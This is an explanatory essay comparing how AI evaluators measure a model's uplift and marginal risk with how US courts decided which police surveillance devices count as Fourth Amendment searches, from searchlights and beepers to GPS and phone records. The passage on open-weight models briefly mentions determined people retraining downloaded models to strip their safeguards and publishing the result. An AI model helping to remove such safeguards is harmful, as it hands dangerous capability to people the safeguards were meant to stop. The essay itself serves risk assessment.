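# New or cheaper capability in AI systems, and how surveillance law has drawn the line

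## What does it mean for a tool to add a new capability?

Some tools let people do things they could not do before, and others make an old task cheaper or easier. A flashlight lets a police officer see at night what the officer could have seen by day. A phone that constantly logs its position can give the police a record of everywhere its owner has been, including on days when nobody suspected the owner. American courts have spent about a century deciding which police tools are more like the flashlight and which are more like the phone, because the answer affects whether officers need a warrant. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for danger now have a similar problem when a model helps someone with a step toward a weapon or a cyberattack. The testers have to work out how much of that help the person could have got without the model.

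### Three meanings of "new capability"

Someone who claims that a technology adds a new capability could mean any of the following:

- The result is *new to the world*: nobody could achieve it before at any realistic price.
- The result is *new to the actor*: some people could already achieve it, but it was out of reach for the person or group in question.
- The technology offers a *cheaper capability*: the actor could already achieve the result, and now gets it with less money, time or skill.

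Suppose a shopkeeper in Ohio who reads only English gets a letter in Hungarian and uses a phone app to translate it. People have translated Hungarian for centuries, so this capability is not new to the world. Whether it is new to the shopkeeper depends on what other help the shopkeeper could have used. It is new compared with what the shopkeeper could read unaided. But if the shopkeeper could have paid a translator $60 and waited two days, the app only made the translation cheaper and faster. A neighbor who grew up in Budapest could already read the letter, so the app would add almost nothing.

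How much a tool adds also depends on the date. An app like this would have added a lot in 1995, but a second app of the same quality adds very little today because the shopkeeper already has the first one. The size of the job can matter too. Translating every foreign-language letter in the national mail, every day, would take more translators than any employer could hire, so for that job the same software might well add a capability that nobody had before.

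The claim "this tool adds a new capability" is incomplete until someone specifies whose abilities, what budget and what date they mean. Together these make up the *baseline*, the situation we compare the tool with.

### How AI evaluators describe what a model adds

AI evaluators call the gain itself *uplift*: the increase in what a person or group can achieve with an AI system, compared with the same people without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

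U = HAI / H

Here HAI is how well people perform with the AI and H is how well they perform without it. If a group completes 10% of a set of tasks without the model and 30% with it, U is 3. Performance can also mean tasks finished per hour, so U can reflect a cheaper capability as well as a higher success rate. If people score zero without the AI and more than zero with it, U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the system has turned someone who could not do the task into a possible threat, and they think it deserves the closest scrutiny.

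The flag marks results that are new to the actor but not necessarily new to the world. It is also only as reliable as the test that found zero successes without AI. Someone who fails at a task in an afternoon might manage it in a month, and a small group might contain nobody who could do it when a larger group would. Vaccaro and colleagues are not quite consistent about what people in the test should have access to. They recommend that people working without AI have search engines, documentation and other ordinary resources, but their example of zero success is a novice who could not synthesize a virus "unaided", which leaves out the search engine. U can also mislead when H is small. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a U of 5, while a rise from 60% to 90% gives a U of only 1.5, even though the second rise adds 30 successes per hundred attempts and the first adds 4.

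Most of the difficulty, then, is in choosing the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform with an AI model and how they perform under a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI. That baseline is roughly what people had before chatbots, so choosing it means choosing a point in time as well as a set of tools.

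The word "baseline" has a second ambiguity, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains. Some researchers use it for a measurement of the same participants before they get the AI, and others use it for a separate group that never gets it. A before-and-after comparison credits the model with whatever participants learned from practice in between. To prevent this confusion, the paper recommends specifying the population, the treatment, the comparator (what the AI-assisted group is compared with) and the outcome before collecting any data. Budget and date are not listed separately, so a researcher has to include them in the description of the comparator. The paper also avoids the label "uplift" because it presupposes an improvement, whereas people sometimes do no better with AI, or do worse.

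*Marginal risk* is related to uplift but concerns harm. It is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, information and other models already create. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how far models that anyone can download increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly had not answered this clearly. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk more broadly, covering the release or deployment of any model and including risks other than deliberate misuse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised lawmakers to center their reasoning on marginal risk by asking whether AI models present risks beyond those that society is used to from earlier technologies,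 such as search engines.

These versions use different baselines. The California question compares AI with the technologies that came before it, while Kapoor and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues also include existing AI models in the baseline. A new model that closely resembles last year's could therefore add a lot of risk by the California measure and hardly any by the others.

Uplift is only one part of marginal risk, because risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A model could help a lot with a dangerous chemical procedure and still add little risk if hardly anyone wants to carry it out or if suppliers refuse to sell the materials. But a slight gain for each of a million would-be fraudsters could add a lot of risk.

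A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Many of these tests do not measure uplift, which is how much the model changes what its users can do. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke harmful behavior from the model. A randomized controlled trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI and compares how they do. Of these methods, only the trial directly estimates uplift. A model might get full marks on a virology exam and still be little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming tends to stop as soon as harmful text appears and rarely checks what a motivated person could have found with an ordinary search.

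Trials can also mislead if the model can do the whole task by itself, because the person may only be passing on its output. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the AI alone, as well as people working with and without it.

How much a wrong estimate matters depends partly on how the developer releases the model. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but opening it cannot be undone. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse and cut off the users responsible. Hosting sites can take down copies of an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues think this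 hinders casual users, but determined people can keep or find copies elsewhere and retrain them to remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply and easily. Once released, though, it becomes one of the tools that everyone already has, which changes the baseline for later models.

### What counts as a search in US law

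In American law, the question of what a tool adds comes up mainly under the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution. The Amendment protects people's right to be secure in "their persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government.

The Fourth Amendment restricts only searches and seizures. If what the police do is neither, they need neither suspicion nor a judge's approval. If it is a search, it must be reasonable. Justice Elena Kagan explained this requirement in her majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone-location records. Officers looking for evidence of a crime must generally first get a warrant from a neutral magistrate. The magistrate needs probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant must specifically describe the scope of the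 search. There are exceptions, most prominently for emergencies.

Calling something a search does not forbid it. In *Chatrie*, the justices ruled that the police had conducted a search when they obtained the records from Google, but left a lower court to decide whether their warrant was good enough.

Courts used to decide whether surveillance was a search by looking for a physical intrusion on private property. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in 1967 in *Katz v. United States*, 389 U.S. 347. Federal agents had listened to a man's side of his calls from a public phone booth, using an electronic device that did not penetrate the booth's wall. The Court held that this was still a search. In a separate opinion, Justice John M. Harlan II set out a two-part test, in a passage reprinted by the National Constitution Center. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society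 must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. This *reasonable expectation of privacy* test became the main test for a search, but a physical trespass to gather information can still count as one under the older property rule.

The *Katz* test is vague, and the justices more or less admit it. In *Chatrie*, Kagan wrote that the Court works from "guideposts" more than from fixed rules. Two of them are that the Fourth Amendment should secure the "privacies of life" against arbitrary power and that it should hinder pervasive surveillance. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search but wanted to drop *Katz*. He argued that the test has no basis in the Amendment's text, and that nobody knows whether it depends on the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect. Kagan answered that the Court has applied *Katz* for some 60 years and repeatedly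 reaffirmed it. This is a good reason for lower courts to keep using the test, but it does not settle which of Gorsuch's two readings is right. Five of the nine justices, including Kagan, supported the majority opinion, so *Katz* remains the law.

Gorsuch's question matters for new technology because, if the test depended only on what people actually expect, protection would shrink each time the public got used to a new device. The Court tried to avoid this in *Kyllo*, a 2001 case about a thermal imager, by using 1791 as its baseline and aiming to preserve the degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted that year.

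### Why the two fields can be compared

Judges and AI evaluators both start from the powers that somebody already has and ask what a tool adds to them. A judge compares the police with a new device to the police without it, and an evaluator compares people with a model to people without one. Both must first choose a baseline, and much of the disagreement in both fields is about that choice. Gorsuch made this kind of comparison in one of his objections in *Chatrie*, when he asked why following a man's movements digitally for an hour or two should be a search if an officer could tail him for just as long without conducting a search.

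The main difference is whose powers are at issue. A court limits one known actor, the state. Judges can find out how the police worked before they had a device, and roughly how many officers and hours that work took. If the court requires a warrant, it also knows who has to get one.

The same open-weight model might save a government laboratory a few weeks and give a lone amateur an ability they never had, and evaluators usually cannot know which of them will download it. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of such models into four groups: ordinary users who rely on off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. Once a model is released, there is no way to restrict it to some of these groups. The groups can also help each other. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result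 for people who could not have removed them themselves.

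## When did courts treat a better sensor as a new power?

The Supreme Court let federal officers use a searchlight without a warrant in 1927 and a wiretap without one in 1928. It still accepts the searchlight, but it overruled the wiretap decision in 1967. Since then it has had to explain why some devices only help officers notice things while others amount to a search. Sometimes the justices have looked mainly at what the device did, and sometimes at where the officers pointed it or how many other people had one.

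### Searchlights, wiretaps and flashlights

One evening in February 1925, during Prohibition, a Coast Guard boatswain caught up with a motorboat beside a schooner 24 miles out to sea. He turned a searchlight on it and found three men and 71 cases of grain alcohol. In *United States v. Lee* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for the Supreme Court that using a searchlight was comparable to using a field glass, and that the Constitution did not prohibit it. The liquor seems to have been on deck, and there was no evidence that the Coast Guard crew had looked under the hatches. Brandeis added that any search at sea would have been lawful anyway because it accompanied a lawful arrest, so the ruling did not depend on the searchlight alone.

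The comparison with a field glass is imperfect. A searchlight shows an officer at night what anyone nearby could see by day, but a field glass can show details nobody could make out from that distance at any hour. Marks (1982) argued in *Telescopes, Binoculars, and the Fourth Amendment* that the police violate privacy when they use magnification to watch what the naked eye could not see from a lawful position. On that view, the Court could have allowed the searchlight without approving binoculars.

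The wiretap case was *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). *The Judicial Response to Mass Police Surveillance* (Rushin, 2011) recounts that Prohibition officers attached small wires to the telephone lines running from four suspects' homes and listened for months, without trespassing on anyone's property. The majority held that this was not a search, because the officers had not entered a home or taken anything tangible. It compared the telephone wires outside a house to the highways they run along. Brandeis, who had approved the searchlight a year earlier, dissented. The Court applied the same physical test in *Goldman v. United States* (1942), allowing officers to listen through an office wall with a detectaphone.

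Under *Olmstead*, how much a device could pick up did not matter as long as it stayed outside. The Court abandoned that rule in *Katz*, the phone-booth case. The sound had reached the outside of the booth, but the caller had shut the door and a passerby could not have made out the words.

Courts have had less trouble with flashlights. In the Supreme Court case *Texas v. Brown* (1983), an officer at a driver's-license checkpoint shone a flashlight into a car and saw the driver drop a knotted balloon, which turned out to contain heroin. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that lighting up the dark interior was not a search, because any member of the public could have looked in through the windows. Only three other justices joined his opinion, so it carries less authority than a majority opinion, but its reasoning is much the same as in *Lee*.

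### Radio beepers on the road and in the home

A beeper is a radio transmitter that sends out regular signals, which someone with a receiver can follow. In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota officers hid one in a five-gallon container of chloroform, with the seller's consent, and followed the buyer. The container was moved to another car and taken into Wisconsin, where the driver began driving evasively. The officers stopped watching the car and lost the signal at about the same time. About an hour later, a helicopter with a receiver picked up the signal again, now stationary near a secluded cabin. After watching the cabin on and off for three days, the officers got a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

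Rehnquist, this time with a majority, held that the officers had not conducted a search. A driver on public roads shows anyone watching where he is going and where he stops. Rehnquist admitted that these officers could not have found the cabin by sight alone, but he did not think it mattered, since a police car could have followed at a distance for the whole journey. He was therefore comparing the beeper with a more successful pursuit than the one that took place, and such a pursuit would have revealed everything the beeper did. He answered the complaint that beepers made the police more effective by saying that the Court had never equated "police efficiency with unconstitutionality". Later rulings on longer and more detailed tracking have limited that answer.

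Rehnquist also wrote that nothing in the Fourth Amendment stopped the officers from augmenting their senses with science and technology "in this case". Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but objected that *Katz* had held the opposite. The words "in this case" matter because Rehnquist's sentence would be wrong as a general statement. The agents in *Katz* had augmented their hearing, and the Court had called it a search.

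A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court reached a different result on the same kind of device. Federal drug agents had put a beeper in one of ten cans of ether. An informant had told them that the buyers would use the ether to extract cocaine from clothing. Over several months the ether moved through three houses and two storage facilities before it reached a rented house in Taos, New Mexico. The agents kept their distance there to avoid being noticed, and used the beeper to confirm that the can was still inside.

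Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that this monitoring was a search. It would plainly have been a search if an agent had crept into the house to check on the can. White saw no difference when an agent used an electronic device to learn what nobody could have observed from outside the *curtilage*, the area immediately around a home that the law treats as part of it. The beeper revealed only that the can was in the house, but the agents were very interested in that fact. Even if they had watched the can go in, they could not have known by looking that it was still there.

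Monitoring the beeper at the second storage facility was not a search, because the receiver was too imprecise to show which locker held the ether. The agents found the locker by walking through the public parts of the building and smelling the ether. White noted that the result would have been different if the beeper had identified the locker. He also held that handing over the can with an unmonitored beeper inside was not a search, because the agents had not yet learned anything from it. Otherwise, he reasoned, an officer who walked down a street carrying a powerful microphone that was switched off would be conducting a search.

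So monitoring a beeper needed no warrant on the highway but generally needed one in a house. In the warehouse, the need for a warrant depended on the receiver's precision. The government objected that agents cannot know in advance where a can will go, and so would have to get a warrant nearly every time. White did not find this compelling. The defendants still lost, because the agents had enough other evidence to justify the warrant for the Taos house.

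### Looking down from the air

In 1986 the Court decided two cases about aircraft. In one, *California v. Ciraolo*, police had a tip that a man was growing marijuana in his backyard, which was behind two fences, one of them ten feet high. As Rushin describes, they flew over in a small plane, photographed the yard and used the photographs to get a warrant. The yard was part of the curtilage, yet the Court held that looking into it from 1,000 feet was not a search. Private and commercial flights were routine, so the owner could not reasonably expect that nobody would see his plants from the air. The plane gave the officers a place to look from, but they did not need anything to enhance their eyesight.

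In the Supreme Court case *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used a much better camera to photograph a 2,000-acre chemical plant from the air. Dow blocked the view into the plant from the ground and refused the EPA's request to inspect it. The agency then sent up a plane without seeking a warrant. The plane made at least six passes, some as low as 1,200 feet, and took about 75 photographs. The trial court in *Dow Chemical Co. v. US, By and Through Gorsuch* found that, when enlarged and magnified, some of the photographs showed pipes and power lines as little as half an inch across.

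The justices held that this was not a search either. They considered the open areas of a factory more like an open field than the yard of a home. They also pointed out that the EPA had used a precise but conventional mapmaking camera rather than "some unique sensory device not available to the public". According to a summary by the Environmental Law Reporter, the Court suggested that warrantless surveillance with sophisticated equipment that the public cannot generally get might be unconstitutional. The availability of a device was now part of the argument, and it came up again fifteen years later.

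### *Kyllo* element by element

An agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Growing it indoors usually takes high-intensity lamps, which give off heat. At 3:20 a.m. on January 16, 1992, two men in a car across the street pointed a thermal imager at the triplex where Kyllo lived. The device converts invisible infrared radiation into an image that shows hot surfaces as white and cool ones as black. The roof over Kyllo's garage and one of his walls were hotter than the rest of his home and much hotter than the neighbors' homes. The agents used the scan, utility bills and informants' tips to get a warrant, and they found more than 100 plants.

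In the Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), five of the nine justices held that the scan was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia's rule for the majority has four elements:

- The police use *sense-enhancing technology*, a device that extends what an officer can see, hear or otherwise detect.
- They obtain any information about the inside of a home.
- They could not otherwise have obtained it without physically intruding into a protected area.
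- The technology is not in general public use.

The government argued that the imager had detected only heat on the outside of the building. Scalia replied that a directional microphone likewise picks up only sound that has left a house, and that the Court had already rejected this argument in *Katz*. His rule applies whether a device sends something through the wall or only collects what comes out. He admitted that the imager was crude, but he wanted a rule that would also cover its successors. The Justice Department was already sponsoring work on a "radar flashlight" that could detect people through interior walls.

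The government also argued that the scan had revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that all details of a home are intimate details, including how warm the owner keeps it. The can of ether in *Karo* was no more personal. He also gave a practical reason. An officer cannot know before a scan whether it will reveal a light left on in a closet or when someone takes a bath, so under a rule that depended on intimacy, the officer would not know when to get a warrant. In *Chatrie* the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this part of *Kyllo* to reject the government's argument that a short stretch of phone-location data is too little to count as a search.

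The requirement that the information be otherwise unobtainable is harder to apply, because it depends on what a court assumes the officers could have done without the sensor. Stevens, in dissent, pointed out that a passerby might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof. Scalia called this irrelevant. Police could learn how many people live in a house by watching it for a year, he wrote, but that would not entitle them to break in and count. He added that on the night in question, nobody outside could have told how warm Kyllo's home was without the imager. This is a much stricter baseline than the one in *Knotts*, where the Court accepted a comparison with a hypothetical police car that had kept the suspect in sight. Scalia did not explain the difference. The two cases may be reconcilable, since careful officers could have kept up with the car that day, but even careful officers could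 not have seen snow melting on Kyllo's roof when there was none.

### Stevens's dissent

Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had made a rule for machines the agents did not have. Their imager measured heat only on the outer surfaces of a building and showed, vaguely, that some were hotter than others. Kyllo's own expert had questioned whether it could do even that reliably. Stevens argued that heat is in the public domain once it leaves a house, like the smell of cooking. The agents had inferred from the image that there were lamps inside, and drawing an inference from something in public view, he said, is not a search. Earlier decisions had already allowed police to draw conclusions about what went on in homes from discarded garbage and utility bills.

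He added that society has good reasons to let officials detect smoke, odorless gases or radiation coming out of a building. He thought the homeowner's privacy interest was trivial, since anyone who wanted to hide an unusual amount of heat could insulate the walls. Stevens would have required a warrant only when a device gave its user "the functional equivalent of actual presence" in a private place. The microphone in *Katz* met that test because it let the agents hear everything that someone in the booth would have heard, whereas a device that measured only how loud the caller was would not have met it.

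Stevens found the majority's rule both too broad and too narrow by that standard. Police would need a warrant to use a machine on a home even if, like a drug-sniffing dog, it detected only illegal drugs, although the Court had held in 1983 that a dog sniff was not a search. The rule was also too narrow because it covered only homes, so it would not protect a phone booth or an office. He thought the Court should have decided only the case before it and left future devices to legislators.

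Stevens's position is stronger on the facts of the case than in its logic. The image was poor, and Kyllo probably would not have felt exposed by the temperature of his garage roof. But a far better thermal imager would still only measure heat leaving the walls, and Stevens had signaled that he would treat a view of activity inside the house as a search. His distinction must therefore depend on the amount of detail, since, as Scalia pointed out, the difference between reading the surface of a wall and seeing through it cannot be what matters. Scalia's rule is easier for an officer to follow because any detail of a home is enough, but it requires a warrant for some very minor discoveries.

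### Which test fits the cases?

Together, these opinions contain four tests of whether a device gives the police a new power. A judge can ask whether it improved a sense the officers already had, whether it revealed something they could not have obtained otherwise, where they pointed it, and how common it was. The table applies these tests to the cases that are still good law, using the majority's or plurality's view where the justices disagreed.

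| Case and device | Improved an existing sense? | Obtainable without the device? | Pointed at | Commonness of the device | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lee*, searchlight | Yes, sight | Yes, by day | Deck of a boat | Not discussed | No |
| *Katz*, microphone | Yes, hearing | No | Closed phone booth | Not discussed | Yes |
| *Brown*, flashlight | Yes, sight | Yes, by day | Inside of a car, through the windows | Not discussed | No |
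| *Knotts*, beeper | No, it used radio | Yes, by following the car | Public roads and land around a cabin | Not discussed | No |
| *Karo*, beeper | No, it used radio | No | Inside of a house | Not discussed | Yes |
| *Ciraolo*, small plane | No, it gave a better position | Yes, by anyone flying over | Fenced backyard | Flights were routine | No |
| *Dow Chemical*, mapping camera | Yes, sight | Partly, from a plane | Open areas of a factory | Commonly used in mapmaking | No |
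| *Kyllo*, thermal imager | No, it used infrared | No | Home | Not in general public use | Yes |

In Rushin's reading of the cases, which draws on the legal scholar Renée McDonald Hutchins, courts presume that officers can use a device without a warrant if it only makes lawful police work more efficient, but require a warrant if it gives them an intrusive ability beyond the human senses. This distinction is close to the one between a cheaper capability and a result that is new to the actor. Rushin concluded in 2011 that the courts' approach would probably allow the police to record the license plate of every passing car, and he urged the courts to change it.

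Rushin's reading gets *Lee*, *Brown* and *Kyllo* right, but taken literally it fails in other cases. People can hear speech but not radio signals, so the beeper in *Knotts* was more extrasensory than the microphone in *Katz*, yet only the microphone required a warrant. Rushin counts the beeper as an efficiency because officers could have followed the car, but that tests whether they could have obtained the information another way. No classification of devices can explain why monitoring the beeper in *Karo* was a search in the house but not on the road. *Kyllo* also fits his distinction less neatly than he suggests. He describes the image as showing the inside of the house, but it showed only heat on the outside, which is why Stevens could treat the imager as little more than a sensitive thermometer.

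The distinction works better when applied to uses of a device than to devices themselves. Officers may use technology to learn what they could lawfully have learned with more effort, but they need a warrant when it tells them something about a private place that they would otherwise have had to enter to find out. Rushin similarly observes that the Court rarely objects to a powerful sensor unless the police use it to intrude on the home. Applied to uses, the distinction fits every case in the table, though it fits *Dow Chemical* mostly because a factory is not a home. Its weak point is the phrase "could lawfully have learned", because a judge can treat almost any device as a mere convenience by imagining enough people who could have observed the same thing. The Court imagined a police car in *Knotts* and an airline passenger in *Ciraolo*.

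### What happens when a device becomes common

The fourth element of *Kyllo*, that the technology is not in "general public use", has held up less well to criticism than the other three. Stevens noted that manufacturers had made nearly 1,000 imagers of the model the agents used, 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor and 5,000 to 6,000 of a competing product, and that anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. Scalia replied that thermal imaging was clearly not "routine" in the way that flying was in *Ciraolo*. He may have been right about 2001, but he gave later courts no number or method for deciding how much use is enough.

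If phone makers put a good thermal camera in every new phone, the police might no longer need a warrant to scan Kyllo's garage, even though the scan would reveal exactly what it revealed in 1992. Stevens called this "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment spreads. It also fits badly with Scalia's own baseline, which is fixed at 1791, when nobody could measure the heat of a wall from across the street. AI developers run into a similar problem when they compare a new model only with models already released.

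The element relies on how many people own a device, which is a poor guide to what they do with it. Binoculars are common, but most people would still be angry to find a neighbor using them to look into a bedroom. *Ciraolo* has the same flaw, because passengers on routine flights hardly ever study the plants in a particular backyard. The reasoning behind the element is still sensible, since it seems odd to bar only the police from looking at something all the neighbors can see.

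A court that wanted to avoid this result could find some support in Scalia's wording. He first wrote that such surveillance is a search "at least where" the technology is not in general public use, which leaves open whether it is still a search when the technology is common. Near the end of the opinion he restated the rule without "at least", as if the device's rarity were one of the conditions. When Stevens challenged him on this, Scalia blamed the Court's earlier decisions, above all *Ciraolo*, and declined to reexamine them.

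## When do many permitted observations add up to a search?

Most of the devices in these cases gave officers one look at a place or helped them follow one journey. A tracker or a phone can record thousands of locations, and a passerby could have seen the person at many of them. Since 2010, judges have argued about whether such a record can be private as a whole when its separate entries are not. The idea that it can comes from an older dispute over criminal records that did not involve police surveillance.

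### Public facts that are hard to find

The FBI keeps "rap sheets" on millions of people, which list their arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee* explains that a CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press requested some of them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and sued when the FBI refused. According to the Reporters Committee, the FBI released its files on two brothers after they died but withheld the rap sheet of Charles Medico, the last surviving brother.

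The Supreme Court sided with the FBI in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a ruling that the Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) describes as unanimous. Although the individual entries on a rap sheet were already public, the Court saw a "vast difference" between a computerized summary and records that someone might find only after "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations". Lawyers use the term *practical obscurity* for the protection that information has when it is not secret but takes effort to find or combine.

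Unlike the separate records, the whole rap sheet showed that there were no other records. Otherwise, it mainly saved a reporter from having to work out which courthouses to visit. The case is also an awkward precedent for limiting the police, because the Court was interpreting a privacy exemption in a statute, and its ruling kept the public from seeing a compilation that the government had already made.

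### Four weeks of one man's driving

Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C., and a drug task force suspected him of running a cocaine ring. As Kerr (2012) recounts in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, agents got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his Jeep. The warrant gave them ten days to install the tracker in the District of Columbia, but they installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. For 28 days, the tracker reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds while it was moving, to within 50 to 100 feet. The resulting 2,000 pages of locations helped connect Jones to a house where investigators found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

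The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out Antoine Jones's conviction in *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), a case named after his co-defendant. Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that four weeks of tracking was a search. The Supreme Court had let officers follow a beeper along public roads in *Knotts*, but Ginsburg read that decision as covering only a single trip, because the justices had expressly left open the question of round-the-clock surveillance.

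Ginsburg then asked whether Jones had exposed a month of his movements to the public. The government argued that officers could lawfully have followed him everywhere. Ginsburg thought the test was instead what a reasonable person expects others might actually do, and he said the likelihood that a stranger would observe a whole month of someone's movements was "essentially nil". This test is much less favorable to the police than the reasoning in *Knotts*, which relied on what officers could have seen by following the car.

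The remaining argument was that a month of public trips must be public because each trip is. Ginsburg answered it with *Reporters Committee*. A month of tracking shows what a person does repeatedly, what he never does and what he does in combination. One visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, he wrote, but a visit followed a few weeks later by a trip to a baby-supply store reveals more. This went further than *Reporters Committee*, because a patient reporter could have assembled a rap sheet from courthouse records, whereas a habit isn't recorded anywhere and has to be inferred from the trips.

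The law professor Orin Kerr named this argument the same day, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*. The *mosaic theory* is the view that observations that are not searches individually can amount to a search when combined. Kerr noted that the three other federal appeals courts to consider GPS tracking had all held that it was not a search. Ginsburg pointed out in his opinion that in two of those cases the defendants had not argued that *Knotts* left the question open. In the third, the court had first ruled that the defendant had no standing to challenge the tracker.

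In *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010), the full D.C. Circuit declined the government's request to rehear the case. Chief Judge David Sentelle and three colleagues, including the future Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissented. Sentelle wrote that under *Knotts* the reasonable expectation of privacy in a trip on public roads is zero, and that the sum of any number of zeros is still zero.

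Sentelle's arithmetic works only if the privacy interest in a set of trips equals the sum of the interests in each trip. But the inference about the woman comes from the pair of visits and their order, so two trips can carry a privacy interest together even if neither does alone. Sentelle's other objections are harder to answer. He could not tell at what point the chance of being followed is so small that driving on a public road becomes private. He also saw no reason why the same argument would not apply to a team of officers who watched a suspect in person for a month, a question Ginsburg had left undecided.

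### Five justices in *Jones*

The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012), and all nine justices agreed that there had been a search. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on property. The agents had trespassed on one of Jones's "effects" when they attached the tracker to the Jeep, so it did not matter how long they used it. Kavanaugh had suggested considering this property argument in 2010. Two concurring opinions, signed by five justices in total, considered the tracking itself, and Kerr reads both as versions of the mosaic theory.

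Justice Samuel Alito wrote for four justices, including Elena Kagan. He argued that, for most crimes, society has assumed that police would not, and mostly could not, record every movement of someone's car for a long period. He considered following a car for a short time still acceptable under *Knotts*, but four weeks surely too long. He declined to say where the line was, and thought it might be different for an "extraordinary" offense.

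Justice Sonia Sotomayor was more worried about what the government could learn. She would ask whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can discover, "more or less at will", their political and religious beliefs and sexual habits. She also wrote that even short-term monitoring can expose a trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a strip club.

By 2012 there were three versions of the theory, each with its own baseline. Ginsburg compared the police with a stranger, Alito compared them with the police of an earlier time, and Sotomayor looked at how much power the tool gave the police over the person tracked. Only Ginsburg and Sotomayor relied much on what the observations revealed together, which was a routine for Ginsburg and beliefs and relationships for Sotomayor. Under Alito's version, tracking a month of ordinary commuting could be a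 search if nobody would have expected officers to record it.

### From the car to the phone

Police who arrest someone can usually search the things that person is carrying, including a handbag, without a warrant. In *Riley v. California* (2014) the Supreme Court refused to extend this rule to cell phones, because of the "vast quantities of personal information" on them. A wallet might hold a photograph of the owner's children, but a phone can hold years of dated photographs, messages and app records that show most of what the owner has done and with whom. The Court treated a large enough difference in quantity as a reason for a different rule. *Riley* is not strictly a mosaic case, though, because looking through someone's phone is a search even if the officer reads a single message. The justices only had to decide whether the arrest allowed police to do it without a warrant.

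The Supreme Court went further in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's *cell-site location information*, the records a phone company makes each time a phone connects to one of its antennas. The records logged his location an average of 101 times a day. Each entry placed him only within a sector of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, but together they tracked his movements, including to homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and placed him near the robberies.

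Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that the police had conducted a search, because people reasonably expect privacy "in the whole of their physical movements". He also gave two reasons that had not applied to the tracker on Jones's Jeep. The records showed past movements, so the police did not have to choose a suspect in advance, and the records covered everyone with a phone.

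The government relied on the *third-party doctrine*, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Court had applied it in the 1970s to bank records and dialed phone numbers. Roberts declined to apply it here, reasoning that nobody really chooses to share a trail of locations by carrying a phone. But he ruled only that obtaining seven days of records was a search, and left open whether the same was true of shorter periods or of requests for every phone in an area. Lower courts could therefore read *Carpenter* as a rule about records covering long periods or about a new kind of database.

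### Planes, poles and license plates

Judges have disagreed about when many permitted observations add up to a search. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the full federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit considered a program in which planes photographed most of Baltimore during the day. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot backward from a crime scene and use cameras on the ground to help identify the person. The majority held that the police conducted a search when they accessed the images, because they could use the images to reconstruct almost anyone's movements. The dissenters stressed that the planes did not fly at night, so the tracks broke off every evening.

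The same summer, in *United States v. Tuggle*, the Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result. Officers had mounted cameras on utility poles near the Illinois home of a suspect, Travis Tuggle, and recorded the front of the house for about 18 months. The judges were uneasy about this but held that it was not a search, since the cameras showed what happened outside one house and not where Tuggle went when he left. In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), six judges of the First Circuit split three to three on whether eight months of similar footage amounted to a search, though all six agreed that prosecutors could use it.

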